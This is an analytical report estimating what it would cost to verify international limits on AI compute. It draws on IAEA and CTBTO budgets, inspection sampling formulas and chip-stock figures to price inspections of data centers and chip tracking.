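# What it would cost to verify international limits on AI compute

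## What would be checked, and which costs are counted

An international limit on AI compute would be an agreement among states to cap, or bring under shared control, the computing power used to build AI models. Each state would want to check whether the others comply. Arms-control specialists call this verification, and its costs include inspectors' salaries, the installation and repair of cameras and sensors, and the working time companies lose during inspections. Researchers have estimated some of these costs, but nobody appears to have published a full budget.

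Compute here means the computing power of AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Training means building a model by running vast amounts of data through it, and inference means using the finished model to answer users. Analysts measure compute either in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in numbers of chips. Because one chip can do several times the work of another, they often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, released in 2022, that would provide the same computing power.

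As of early December 2026, no states have agreed to limit AI compute. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda in which the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and open a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI, as Bessent told CNBC in remarks carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump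 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with that agreement. In the same week, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. In the United States, companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those auditors will check the safety of models, not the amount of compute. Employees of AI companies have publicly called for the tools needed to verify a limit.

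### Why the limits fall on compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy, but compute requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on that difference. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives five arguments for starting with compute. The most capable models require it, and the amount used to train them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are detectable. Governments can withhold chips, and they can also count them. Finally, few companies make them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

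How visible a forbidden training run is depends on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for governing AI through its hardware. Four of them contain a compute threshold, and the level above which they ban training outright ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer gets half of that in practice and trains for 100 days, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 230,000 H100s, one of 10²⁵ about 2,300, and one of 10²⁴ about 230 (own arithmetic).

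Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and that satellites can reliably find only data centers larger than that, mainly by their cooling equipment. At the same ratio, the largest of the three runs would draw 230 megawatts and the middle one 2.3 (own arithmetic). The usual claim that large training runs need thousands of chips in visible buildings is therefore safe for a limit near 10²⁷ but doubtful at 10²⁵. A cheater could also train for longer on fewer chips, or split the work across sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits, argues in the *Summary* (2026) of its verification work that once inspectors watch the very large data centers, cheaters have a reason to spread a run across many smaller ones.

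### Two questions for the verifier

A verifier has to check whether a state is using its reported chips as it says, and whether it has large numbers of unreported chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the task in much the same way for rules on activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. But it sorts by use, so a secret job at a known data center counts as "undeclared". Sorting by place is more convenient for counting costs. An inspector at a declared site (a data center, chip factory or storage facility that the state has reported) can look for secret jobs during the same visit, while finding an undeclared site, which the state should have reported but did not, requires an entirely different kind of search.

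Checking how reported chips are used is harder than counting them, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. To learn whether one run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. The answers would also reveal to a rival how fast the country could mobilise its compute. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, focuses on this problem.

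Unreported chips matter because undeclared activity was a weak point in nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

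Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem of unreported chips into tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site and finding chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. They argue that if the tracking works, the search is necessary only at the start, because no new chips can be diverted and hidden. Tracking would then be a permanent expense and searching mostly an initial one. But few governments would trust the tracking to catch every chip, so some searching would probably continue every year.

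### One imagined agreement and the work it creates

The same War on the Rocks article contains a test case specific enough for its cost to be estimated. In it, the United States and China agree that anyone in either country who plans a training run above a set number of operations on covered chips must declare it in advance and let monitors follow it. Both countries can keep developing AI, and each gets warning of what the other is building. Laws in both countries require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and can request managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The article describes the case as deliberately demanding and does not propose it as a design, since a real regime would need the help of other states that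 host chips.

The secretariat would be the inspectorate, which carries out the checks. It would have at least six jobs, judging by the chip inspection scheme that Baker sketched in 2023 and the ten verification methods that Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) collected in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

1. Take the opening inventory. Each state declares its data centers, chip stores and factories, and the inspectorate sets up a chip registry, a record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where.
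2. Follow new chips. Instruments or staff at the factories count production, and someone confirms that each shipment arrives at a declared site and, years later, that worn-out chips really go to scrap.
3. Inspect declared sites. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random, ask the operator to produce those chips, examine them for tampering, and look for chips or rooms that nobody reported.
4. Check what the chips do. The secretariat tests the records of declared runs, perhaps with hardware-enabled mechanisms (devices or functions in or beside a chip that report or restrict its use), and may repeat part of a run on a small cluster that both sides trust.
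5. Look for undeclared sites, through satellite images, electricity data, customs and financial records, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect place at the inspectorate's demand.
6. Deal with doubtful cases. Analysts, lawyers and diplomats have to decide whether a mismatch is a clerical error or a breach.

Some of these costs would not appear in the inspectorate's accounts. In a comparison of treaty texts, AMC Insights (2026) found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. Satellites and signals intelligence belong to individual states, and the clauses that protect their use appear only in bilateral treaties. Much of the fifth job would therefore fall to intelligence agencies, which already have satellites and do not publish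 what a given search costs. The inspectorate's budget could look small only because its member states pay for the hard part themselves.

A stricter agreement would need the same six jobs done in far greater volume. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or a modest company could afford.

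### Five kinds of cost

Research and development comes first, because some of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the checks built into chips and the devices attached to them. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, though five years of serious effort might change that. But whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little preparation.

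Installation is a one-off expense that covers taking the inventory, fitting sensors and cameras, and building the trusted cluster. It could rise considerably if older chips prove too insecure to monitor and owners have to replace them, a possibility that Baker, Kulp and colleagues raise.

The third cost is the yearly running cost, which covers salaries, travel, repairs, satellite images and the secretariat's offices. Inspectorates measure their work on the ground in person-days of inspection, where one person-day is one inspector at a site for one day. Running costs trade off against the first two. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that reliable automatic checks would make continuous monitoring less expensive, so a regime that spends more on devices may need fewer inspectors. They also expect monitoring to cost more as the threshold falls, because more actors become able to break the rules.

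These three kinds make up the direct cost, which is what the inspectorate and governments spend on checking. Compliance cost falls on chip makers and data-center operators. They lose output while inspectors handle their chips, may have to accept slower computing, and pay staff to accompany the inspectors. They also risk exposing their secrets. The War on the Rocks article warns that even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better tools. No published estimate puts a dollar value on that risk.

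The last kind of cost is the economic value lost because of the limit itself, meaning the models that nobody trains and the income and inventions that would have come from them. Any cost that would remain if verification were perfect and free belongs to the limit, not to verification. That cost would be very small under the imagined US–Chinese agreement, because developers may go ahead with any run once they have declared it. It could be very large under the ban at 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose.

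Published estimates often mix these kinds of cost. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) discuss the cost of capping how fast chips exchange data, a method meant to make large training runs impractical. Within a few sentences they mention hiring inspectors (running cost), developing monitoring hardware (probably a small cost, they think), less efficient inference (compliance cost) and the possible need to block image generation. Blocking image generation is a compliance cost, although it resembles value lost to the limit. The limit concerns training, and image generation would suffer only because a cap on data exchange would restrict both. A more precise method would avoid the loss. Baker's 2023 figures mix costs to a lesser extent, counting both the funding of inspections and the interruption of data centers as "direct" costs.

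### The published estimates

The estimates below all concern checks between states.

| Source | Date | What is costed | Unit | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | April 2023 | Visits to data centers and chip factories | Inspections a year, against the IAEA's | International agreement |
| Baker | April 2023 | Examination of individual chips | Chips a year relative to world output, against items the IAEA examines | International agreement |
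| Baker | April 2023 | Data-center work lost to inspections | Share of world output, against nuclear plants' losses | International agreement |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | June 2025 | Bringing hardware-enabled mechanisms into use | Dollars and years | Checks between rival states |
| Scher and Thiergart | June 2025 | Inspectors, hardware, slower inference, blocked images | None; described in words | International agreement |

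Baker concludes that on all three of his measures the burden would be either lower than the IAEA's or less than ten times as large, which is a wide margin for anyone setting a budget. The UN board's estimate is the only one in dollars. The experts behind it gave answers ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years, for production at scale, to impossible. Even the optimistic figure cannot cover much beyond development. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even $90 million would come to less than $5 per chip (own arithmetic), hardly enough to fit and maintain a secure device.

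Other figures come from national policy and need adjusting before they can be used for a treaty. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, the US State Department's program of checks on exported defence goods, as a precedent for tracking chips. In a program like that, a government only has to satisfy itself about its own country's exports. Under a treaty, the evidence also has to convince a rival that suspects the inspectors, the instruments and their manufacturers. That probably means more people at each site and equipment that both sides have taken apart and examined. None of the five estimates in the table gives a yearly running cost in money. The nearest guide is the accounts of existing inspectorates.

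## What the IAEA and the CTBTO cost, and what the money buys

The IAEA checks nuclear sites mainly by sending inspectors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. An AI inspectorate would probably need both visits and sensors, and the two bodies' accounts give a rough price for each.

### The IAEA's budget

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Member states fund it through compulsory dues. The agency budgets at a notional rate of one dollar to the euro. At an illustrative rate of $1.15, used for the conversions below unless otherwise noted, the total is about $508 million.

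The IAEA spends most of that money on work other than inspection. It supports nuclear power, cancer treatment and agricultural research, and it sets safety standards. Its verification programme, which includes safeguards (the system of reports, inspections and monitoring for nuclear material), receives €171.4 million ($197 million), or 39 percent of the operating budget.

Even this figure leaves out some costs. The agency seeks donations for another €51 million of verification work and equipment that the regular budget does not cover. With that work included, verification needs €223.7 million ($257 million) in 2026. Verification also relies on lawyers, auditors and managers who serve the whole agency. A share of their cost proportional to verification's size would add about €47 million to the regular-budget figure (own arithmetic). An AI inspectorate that was not part of a larger body would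 have to pay for all such services itself.

The IAEA also pays for its retired officials' health insurance as the bills arrive, and at the end of 2023 it owed €409 million in future benefits, nearly a year's budget. A new inspectorate that copied this practice would look inexpensive in its first decades, when it had few retirees.

Within the verification programme, the three divisions that inspect particular groups of countries receive €68.6 million. Instruments, computer systems, information analysis and laboratories together cost slightly more, about €70 million (own arithmetic). The instruments include cameras, radiation detectors, and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. By 2022, equipment in 32 states was sending the agency more than 1,790 data streams. The laboratories analyse samples inspectors bring back, and the analysts compare all this with what each state has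 reported.

### Cost per visit, per day and per site

By its own count, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. These included ordinary inspections and other visits.

The number of days that inspectors spend in the field is harder to determine. In 2021, quarantine rules added 2,136 days, slightly more than 14 percent of that year's total, so the total was about 15,000 days, or 13,000 without quarantine (own arithmetic). These figures include travel and rest days. The number of person-days of inspection, when an inspector is at a site, must therefore be lower, and the cost of each must be higher than the cost of a day in the field.

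The table divides three versions of the verification budget by these counts. All the divisions are own arithmetic.

| Spending counted | Total | Per verification activity | Per day in the field | Per facility or location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inspecting divisions | €68.6 million | €23,000 | €5,300 | €53,000 |
| Whole verification programme, regular budget | €171.4 million | €57,000 | €13,000 | €132,000 |
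| Same programme, plus work that depends on donors | €223.7 million | €75,000 | €17,000 | €172,000 |

In dollars, the middle row comes to about $66,000 per activity, $15,000 per day and $152,000 per site. These figures divide 2026 money by activity in 2024 and 2021. The error from mixing years is probably smaller than the gaps between the rows.

One more visit to a site that inspectors already know would cost much less than the average visit. The IAEA has the same laboratories, databases and analysts in Vienna whether inspectors make 3,000 visits a year or 3,100. Staff costs make up 74 percent of its operating budget and hardly change until the workload requires another hire. Travel costs do rise with each visit, and the whole agency plans to spend €18.2 million on travel from the 2026 operating budget. Even if verification staff did all of that travelling, it would cost about €6,000 per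 activity, or €1,400 per day in the field (own arithmetic), roughly a tenth of the average cost.

Planners also try to get more out of each trip, as the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes. For every state, a group of specialists works out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb and how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less, and routes that involve the most sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive checks. The group then looks for ways to meet several objectives in one visit. By mid-2025 the agency had applied a revised version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

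The average cost is the better guide for a new inspectorate, which would have to create its laboratories, databases and procedures from nothing. The cost of an extra visit matters later, for example when governments are deciding whether to inspect each data center two or four times a year.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. In mid-2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a simplified arrangement meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA spends little time in most of them. In the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, it applies safeguards only at selected facilities. So the IAEA has never had to budget for thoroughly inspecting the two countries that an AI agreement would most need to cover.

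### Iran, a demanding mandate in one country

In July 2015 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's head, estimated that work in Iran had cost the agency $1 million a month since November 2013, when Iran first allowed limited inspection of certain sites as a condition for talks. Defense One reported the estimate in *The Tiny, Cash-Strapped Agency at the Heart of the Iran Deal*, just after Iran and six powers concluded their nuclear deal. That rate, $12 million a year, was a little over 3 percent of the agency's regular budget at the time (own arithmetic). Amano also described a pool of about 150 inspectors to monitor the deal but had not yet worked out their cost.

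A month later the agency put the additional cost of monitoring the deal at about €9.2 million a year, which is very little for 150 inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts an IAEA inspector's pay at between $80,000 and $130,000 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, 150 salaries would total $12 million, before flights, cameras or laboratory work (own arithmetic).

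The likely explanation is that the estimates count only the costs that the Iran work added, not the salaries of staff already on the payroll. The agency set up an office for Iran with more than 250 staff, most of whom came from other safeguards work, which had to manage with fewer people because they were not permanently replaced. At an average of $100,000 each, the office's salaries alone would have come to $25 million a year, more than twice the additional cost that the agency announced (own arithmetic).

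The $1 million a month covered the expansion of an inspectorate that already had trained people, instruments and legal agreements. A new AI inspectorate would have no staff to transfer, so $25 million a year, plus equipment and travel, is a safer benchmark for a comparable effort in one country. Even that may be too low for a country with many large data centers, since Iran had only a modest number of nuclear sites.

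An inspectorate can also go on paying for capacity it cannot use. Field verification in Iran stopped in February 2026, and by June inspectors had made only one routine inspection since then, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026). The agency also stays ready to return to North Korea. Expelling inspectors therefore saves the inspectorate little money, because its staff have to remain available.

### The CTBTO's sensors

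The CTBTO's 2026 budget is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The total is $139.3 million at the organization's budget rate of one dollar to the euro, or about $148 million at $1.15 to the euro (own arithmetic).

The money mainly supports a network that will consist of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, some record sound in the oceans, some record very low-frequency sound in the air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, the organization had tested and certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

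The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The CTBTO therefore does not carry out on-site inspections of suspected tests. It employs 33 people to prepare for them, and planned a large field exercise in Namibia in 2026, its first since 2014. Its budget is thus close to the cost of a regime that relies on sensors and prepares for inspections but does not carry them out.

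Officials have often described the verification system as an investment of about $1 billion, a round figure that does not cleanly separate construction from the early years of operation. If this is roughly right, the 337 facilities cost about $3 million each to establish, and seven years of budgets at the current level would equal the original investment (own arithmetic). The 2026 budget works out to about $450,000 for each of the 307 certified facilities, including a share of headquarters costs (own arithmetic).

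Construction is hard to separate from operation because the network's equipment constantly needs replacing. In 2025 the organization spent $158.0 million, including $23.5 million from a fund for capital investment. It repaired, upgraded or gave technical support to more than 130 stations and sent 350 shipments to 63 of the countries that host them. It has still put off replacing major equipment, though it does not consider it viable to keep running devices past their useful life. If a billion-dollar network lasted 20 years, replacing it would cost an average of about $50 million a year, roughly twice what the organization spent from the capital fund in 2025 (own arithmetic).

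People also have to interpret the sensor data. The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025, with 103 in the division that receives and analyses the data and 78 in the division responsible for the stations. Some detections are ambiguous, and member states want to see the evidence as well as a verdict. An AI regime built on power readings and chip reports would probably need a similar staff of analysts, although software might do more of the sorting.

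The budgets of the IAEA and the CTBTO are imperfect measures of what verification requires, because they also depend on what governments are willing to pay. IAEA members refused an increase of 3.8 percent a year to cover inflation in 2026 and 2027. The G-77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, described the second year's freeze as a further reduction. By June 2026 the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their dues, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The CTBTO collected about 84 percent of its dues in 2025, down from 95 percent of the dollar portion and 93 percent of the euro portion a year earlier. Its members had still not agreed on a 2027 budget when the EU addressed them in a statement.

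### What carries over to AI chips

The IAEA's way of allocating inspection effort would suit AI. It defines a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and sets a deadline for detecting that this much is missing. The quantity and deadline are 8 kilograms and three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 10 tonnes and a year for natural uranium. An AI inspectorate could choose a number of H100-equivalents and a deadline shorter than the forbidden training run would take, then concentrate on the sites that hold that many chips. Most countries would then need few visits.

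The IAEA saves money partly because making a bomb is slow. It classes any route to a bomb that takes up to two years as short. A state with enough chips in one data center, however, could start a forbidden run the day after an inspection. Every country with a large stock of chips would always be in the equivalent of the IAEA's most demanding category, which suggests that the average cost per site would be higher than in the nuclear case unless instruments did most of the monitoring.

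Nuclear material is also easier to measure than chips. Inspectors can weigh it, and a laboratory can identify it from a small sample. Detectors at a gate can pick up its radiation, whereas a chip that is switched off emits nothing distinctive and fits in a suitcase. Even a correct count of chips would not show how they are used, which is harder to determine.

The CTBTO's total cost cannot serve as a flat price for monitoring AI compute worldwide, because the number of sensors would rise with the number of sites. A few hundred CTBTO stations can cover the whole planet because an underground explosion sends vibrations through the Earth for thousands of kilometres, but a training run sends out no such signal. Satellites can find the largest data centers, but information about what the chips are doing has to come from the data center or its power and network connections. The CTBTO's yearly cost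 per facility is a better guide, though a power meter in a data center should cost far less to maintain than a station on a remote island.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless recommend a design closer to the CTBTO's. It would rely mainly on data about electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, combined with voluntary reports from companies. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely and inspect other sites when the data looked wrong or a member state asked. This could be inexpensive if governments and companies already collect most of the data. The savings would shrink if rivals distrusted one another's figures and insisted on installing their own instruments.

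Replacing sensors with people would be very expensive. Under a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. If all thirty were always there, they spent about 11,000 inspector-days a year at a single site (own arithmetic). IAEA inspectors spend about 13,000 days a year in the field worldwide. Permanent teams might be affordable at a few chip factories, but not at hundreds of data centers.

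Monitoring equipment helps the IAEA send fewer inspectors to sites, though the early savings were modest. In 2010 the agency estimated that sending data directly to headquarters had saved about 277 person-days of inspection. The savings may be larger now that it receives far more data. The agency also tries to have monitoring designed into new types of reactor before anyone builds them. Data centers are built much faster than reactors, so a similar effort for AI would have to begin well before an agreement, or companies would have to fit the equipment into buildings already in use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools individually for use on AI, which is more practical than asking whether the IAEA as a whole is a good model.

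Finally, chips age quickly. A kilogram of plutonium is about as useful for a weapon today as it was decades ago, so the IAEA can keep its quantities and deadlines for a long time. A limit set in numbers of chips would need regular revision as chips improved. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months and expect inspection rules to need continuous revision. The IAEA spends €9.5 million a year, under 6 percent of its verification budget, on concepts and planning. An AI inspectorate would probably spend a larger share on such work, and would have to replace its instruments more often than the CTBTO does. Obsolescence would also save some money, because chips that a state hid before the agreement would lose value each year and the inspectorate could eventually stop looking for them.

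## Inspecting data centers

Visits to declared data centers are the part of verification that most resembles the IAEA's existing work. They also have the fullest published estimate, Baker's 2023 comparison with the IAEA. The comparison doesn't include a dollar cost for the visits, but we can estimate one roughly from the IAEA's average costs.

### What happens on a visit

Most of the inspection procedure comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal to enforce rules on AI training by examining the chips used for it. An inspection would have six steps.

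1. The operator reports the serial number and location of every AI chip it holds, and the inspectorate enters them in the chip registry.
2. The inspectorate draws serial numbers at random and, at short notice, asks to see those chips.
3. The operator produces them. Inspectors can travel to the building, which makes sense when the sample includes several chips there. Alternatively, the operator can send the servers to a neutral site, after taking out storage drives and other sensitive parts. That would suit an operator that does not want foreign inspectors in its building.
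4. Inspectors compare each serial number with the one they asked for. A match shows that the operator still has the chip and has not secretly sold it.
5. They read the chip's log. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software would save, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of whatever part of a model is in its memory. Inspectors would check that each fingerprint fits a training run the operator has reported.
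6. They look for tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but most of the methods damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

Baker also proposes searching the building. Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, look into rooms that should contain none, and compare the layout with the declared plans. Other inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips out of a room before the search reaches it. An operator could also claim that a requested chip had left for another site the day before. To counter this, Baker would require sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

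Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Reading the logs would have to wait, because many existing chips lack the security features needed for trustworthy logs. For now, inspectors visiting a data center could confirm that the chips are present and intact, but not what they have been computing.

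### How many chips to examine

Inspectors need to find only one of the chips involved in a violation, so a sample is enough. Suppose there are N chips and a violation involves M of them. A chip drawn at random is innocent with probability 1 − M/N. If inspectors draw n chips, the chance that all of them are innocent is (1 − M/N) to the power n. Baker's formula sets that chance equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired probability of detection, and solves for n:

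n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

- n is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- F is the number of rounds of sampling in a year.
- p is the probability that one round catches the violation.
- M is the number of chips that a violation requires.
- N is the number of chips from which inspectors draw.

Baker set p at 90 percent, and his results imply one round a year. He assumed a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. For comparison, Google trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips in two months. He set N at 2.5 billion, far more chips than existed, to see whether inspection would remain manageable. The formula then gives a sample of 58,000 chips a year if a violation takes 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it takes 10,000.

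The real stock is more than a hundred times smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (8 January 2026) puts it above 15 million H100-equivalents, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Cuofano's newsletter article *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, close to the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. With a stock (N) of 20 million, inspectors would need to examine about 4,600 chips a year to catch a violation that takes 10,000 chips, and about 460 to catch one that takes 100,000 (own arithmetic). But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Another tripling would bring it to about 60 million and raise the sample of 4,600 to about 13,800 (own arithmetic).

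These counts are approximate. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its counts include delivered chips that may not yet be running and do not subtract retired ones. The sample grows in proportion to N, so a 25% error in the count changes the sample size by 25%. The inspectorate would have a better count of its own after the opening inventory.

Inspectors examine physical chips, though, not H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of Google's TPU v5e chips provides about a fifth of an H100's computing power, and AMD's MI300X about 1.3 times as much (own arithmetic). If every chip were equally likely to be selected, inspectors would spend much of their time on weak chips that a cheater would be unlikely to use. They could make each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power, and the formula would then work with M and N both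 in H100-equivalents.

### Shavit's version of the formula

Shavit starts from the size of the forbidden run and not from a number of chips. Inspectors need to examine at least s chips in each round, where

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number one chip performs per day, T is the run's length in days, and C is the number of chips in the pool. H / (a × T × C) is therefore the fraction of the pool that the run occupies, which corresponds to M/N in Baker's formula. Tm is the number of days between rounds, and f is the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day. The term with e is the chance that a chip has saved at least one fingerprint since the last round. If a chip saves one fingerprint every ten days and rounds are 30 days apart, this chance is 95 percent.

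Shavit calculates that doing a secret run more slowly on fewer chips would improve a cheater's odds of evasion by less than 5 percent, because a longer run gives inspectors more rounds in which to catch it. Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to one secret run, so the inspectorate would have to sample from the world's chips as if they had a single owner.

In Shavit's worldwide example, inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

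Shavit's sample is 50 times larger than Baker's 4,600 chips, mostly because the violation it is meant to catch is much smaller. At full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, roughly 30 times Shavit's run. For a violation of that size and a pool of 20 million H100s, Shavit's formula gives about 4,800 chips a year (own arithmetic), almost the same as Baker's figure. The sample size therefore depends mainly on where the treaty sets its limit.

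Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. A fingerprint from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before exceeding the limit. To enforce the limit exactly, an inspectorate would have to set its detection threshold at half the limit and double its sample.

### Baker's comparison with the IAEA

Baker used these samples to ask whether AI inspections would burden states more than nuclear inspections already do.

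He first compared the number of visits with the IAEA's workload, which was about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time ranged from 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and presumably far fewer had advanced AI chips. The main chip manufacturers each had fewer than 20 modern factories. Inspectors could therefore visit even 1,000 data centers almost three times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total. He suggested that governments could license only a limited number of sites if they multiplied too fast.

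He estimated that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year and examines another 140,000 items during yearly inventories. The inventory figure assumes that inspectors visit 80 percent of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each. His estimate of 58,000 to 580,000 chips ranges from about a third of the combined total of 165,000 to about 3.5 times that total (own arithmetic).

Baker divides both numbers by world output, reasoning that only a much richer world could own billions of chips. At a deliberately low price of $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about what the world then spent on research and development in a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive to derive an average price of about $25,000 for the H100 and its successor, the H200. At that price, $2.5 trillion would buy 100 million chips, and inspectors would need to examine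 about 23,000 of them to catch a violation that takes 10,000 (own arithmetic). By this measure, Baker probably overstated the difficulty of inspection. But Shavit points out that the sample has to grow as chips become faster, because a cheater then needs fewer of them for the same run.

The last measure is output lost while inspectors are at work. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of world output, so if the average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002 percent of world output. For AI, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for one day. He also made the very cautious assumption that AI chips produced all of the world's output. The resulting loss was 0.006 percent, about three times the nuclear figure.

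The number of chips in the world makes almost no difference to this result. When M is much smaller than N, log(1 − M/N) is very close to −M/N, and the formula becomes

n / N ≈ F × 2.3 / M

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10 and comes from the 90 percent chance of detection. With M at 10,000 and one round a year, inspectors examine 0.023 percent of all chips, whether there are 600,000 of them or 600 billion. Multiplying by 100 idle chips and dividing by 365 days gives 0.006 percent.

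On this basis Baker judged the burden "lower than or roughly similar" to the IAEA's, where "similar" meant less than ten times as large. He called the inputs extremely rough and warned against treating the results as robust predictions. Ten times the IAEA's yearly verification budget is nearly $2 billion (own arithmetic), so his conclusion is consistent with anything from a small agency to a very expensive one. Dividing by world output also shows what the world could afford, which may differ from what governments will pay.

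Inspecting only once a year is another weakness because, under Baker's assumptions, inspectors could discover a violation long after the run had finished. To have a 90 percent chance of catching 10,000 chips in any given month, they would need to check about 55,000 chips a year over twelve rounds (own arithmetic). That is still only a third of the number of items that Baker attributes to the IAEA.

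### How many data centers there are now

Baker's range of 100 to 1,000 sites dates from 2023, and no public list covers every AI data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems that had at least 1 percent of the leading system's computing power when they started. It covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If the missing systems resembled the listed ones, there would be 2,500 to 5,000 in total (own arithmetic). Several systems may share a site, and some are probably obsolete because the list goes back to 2019.

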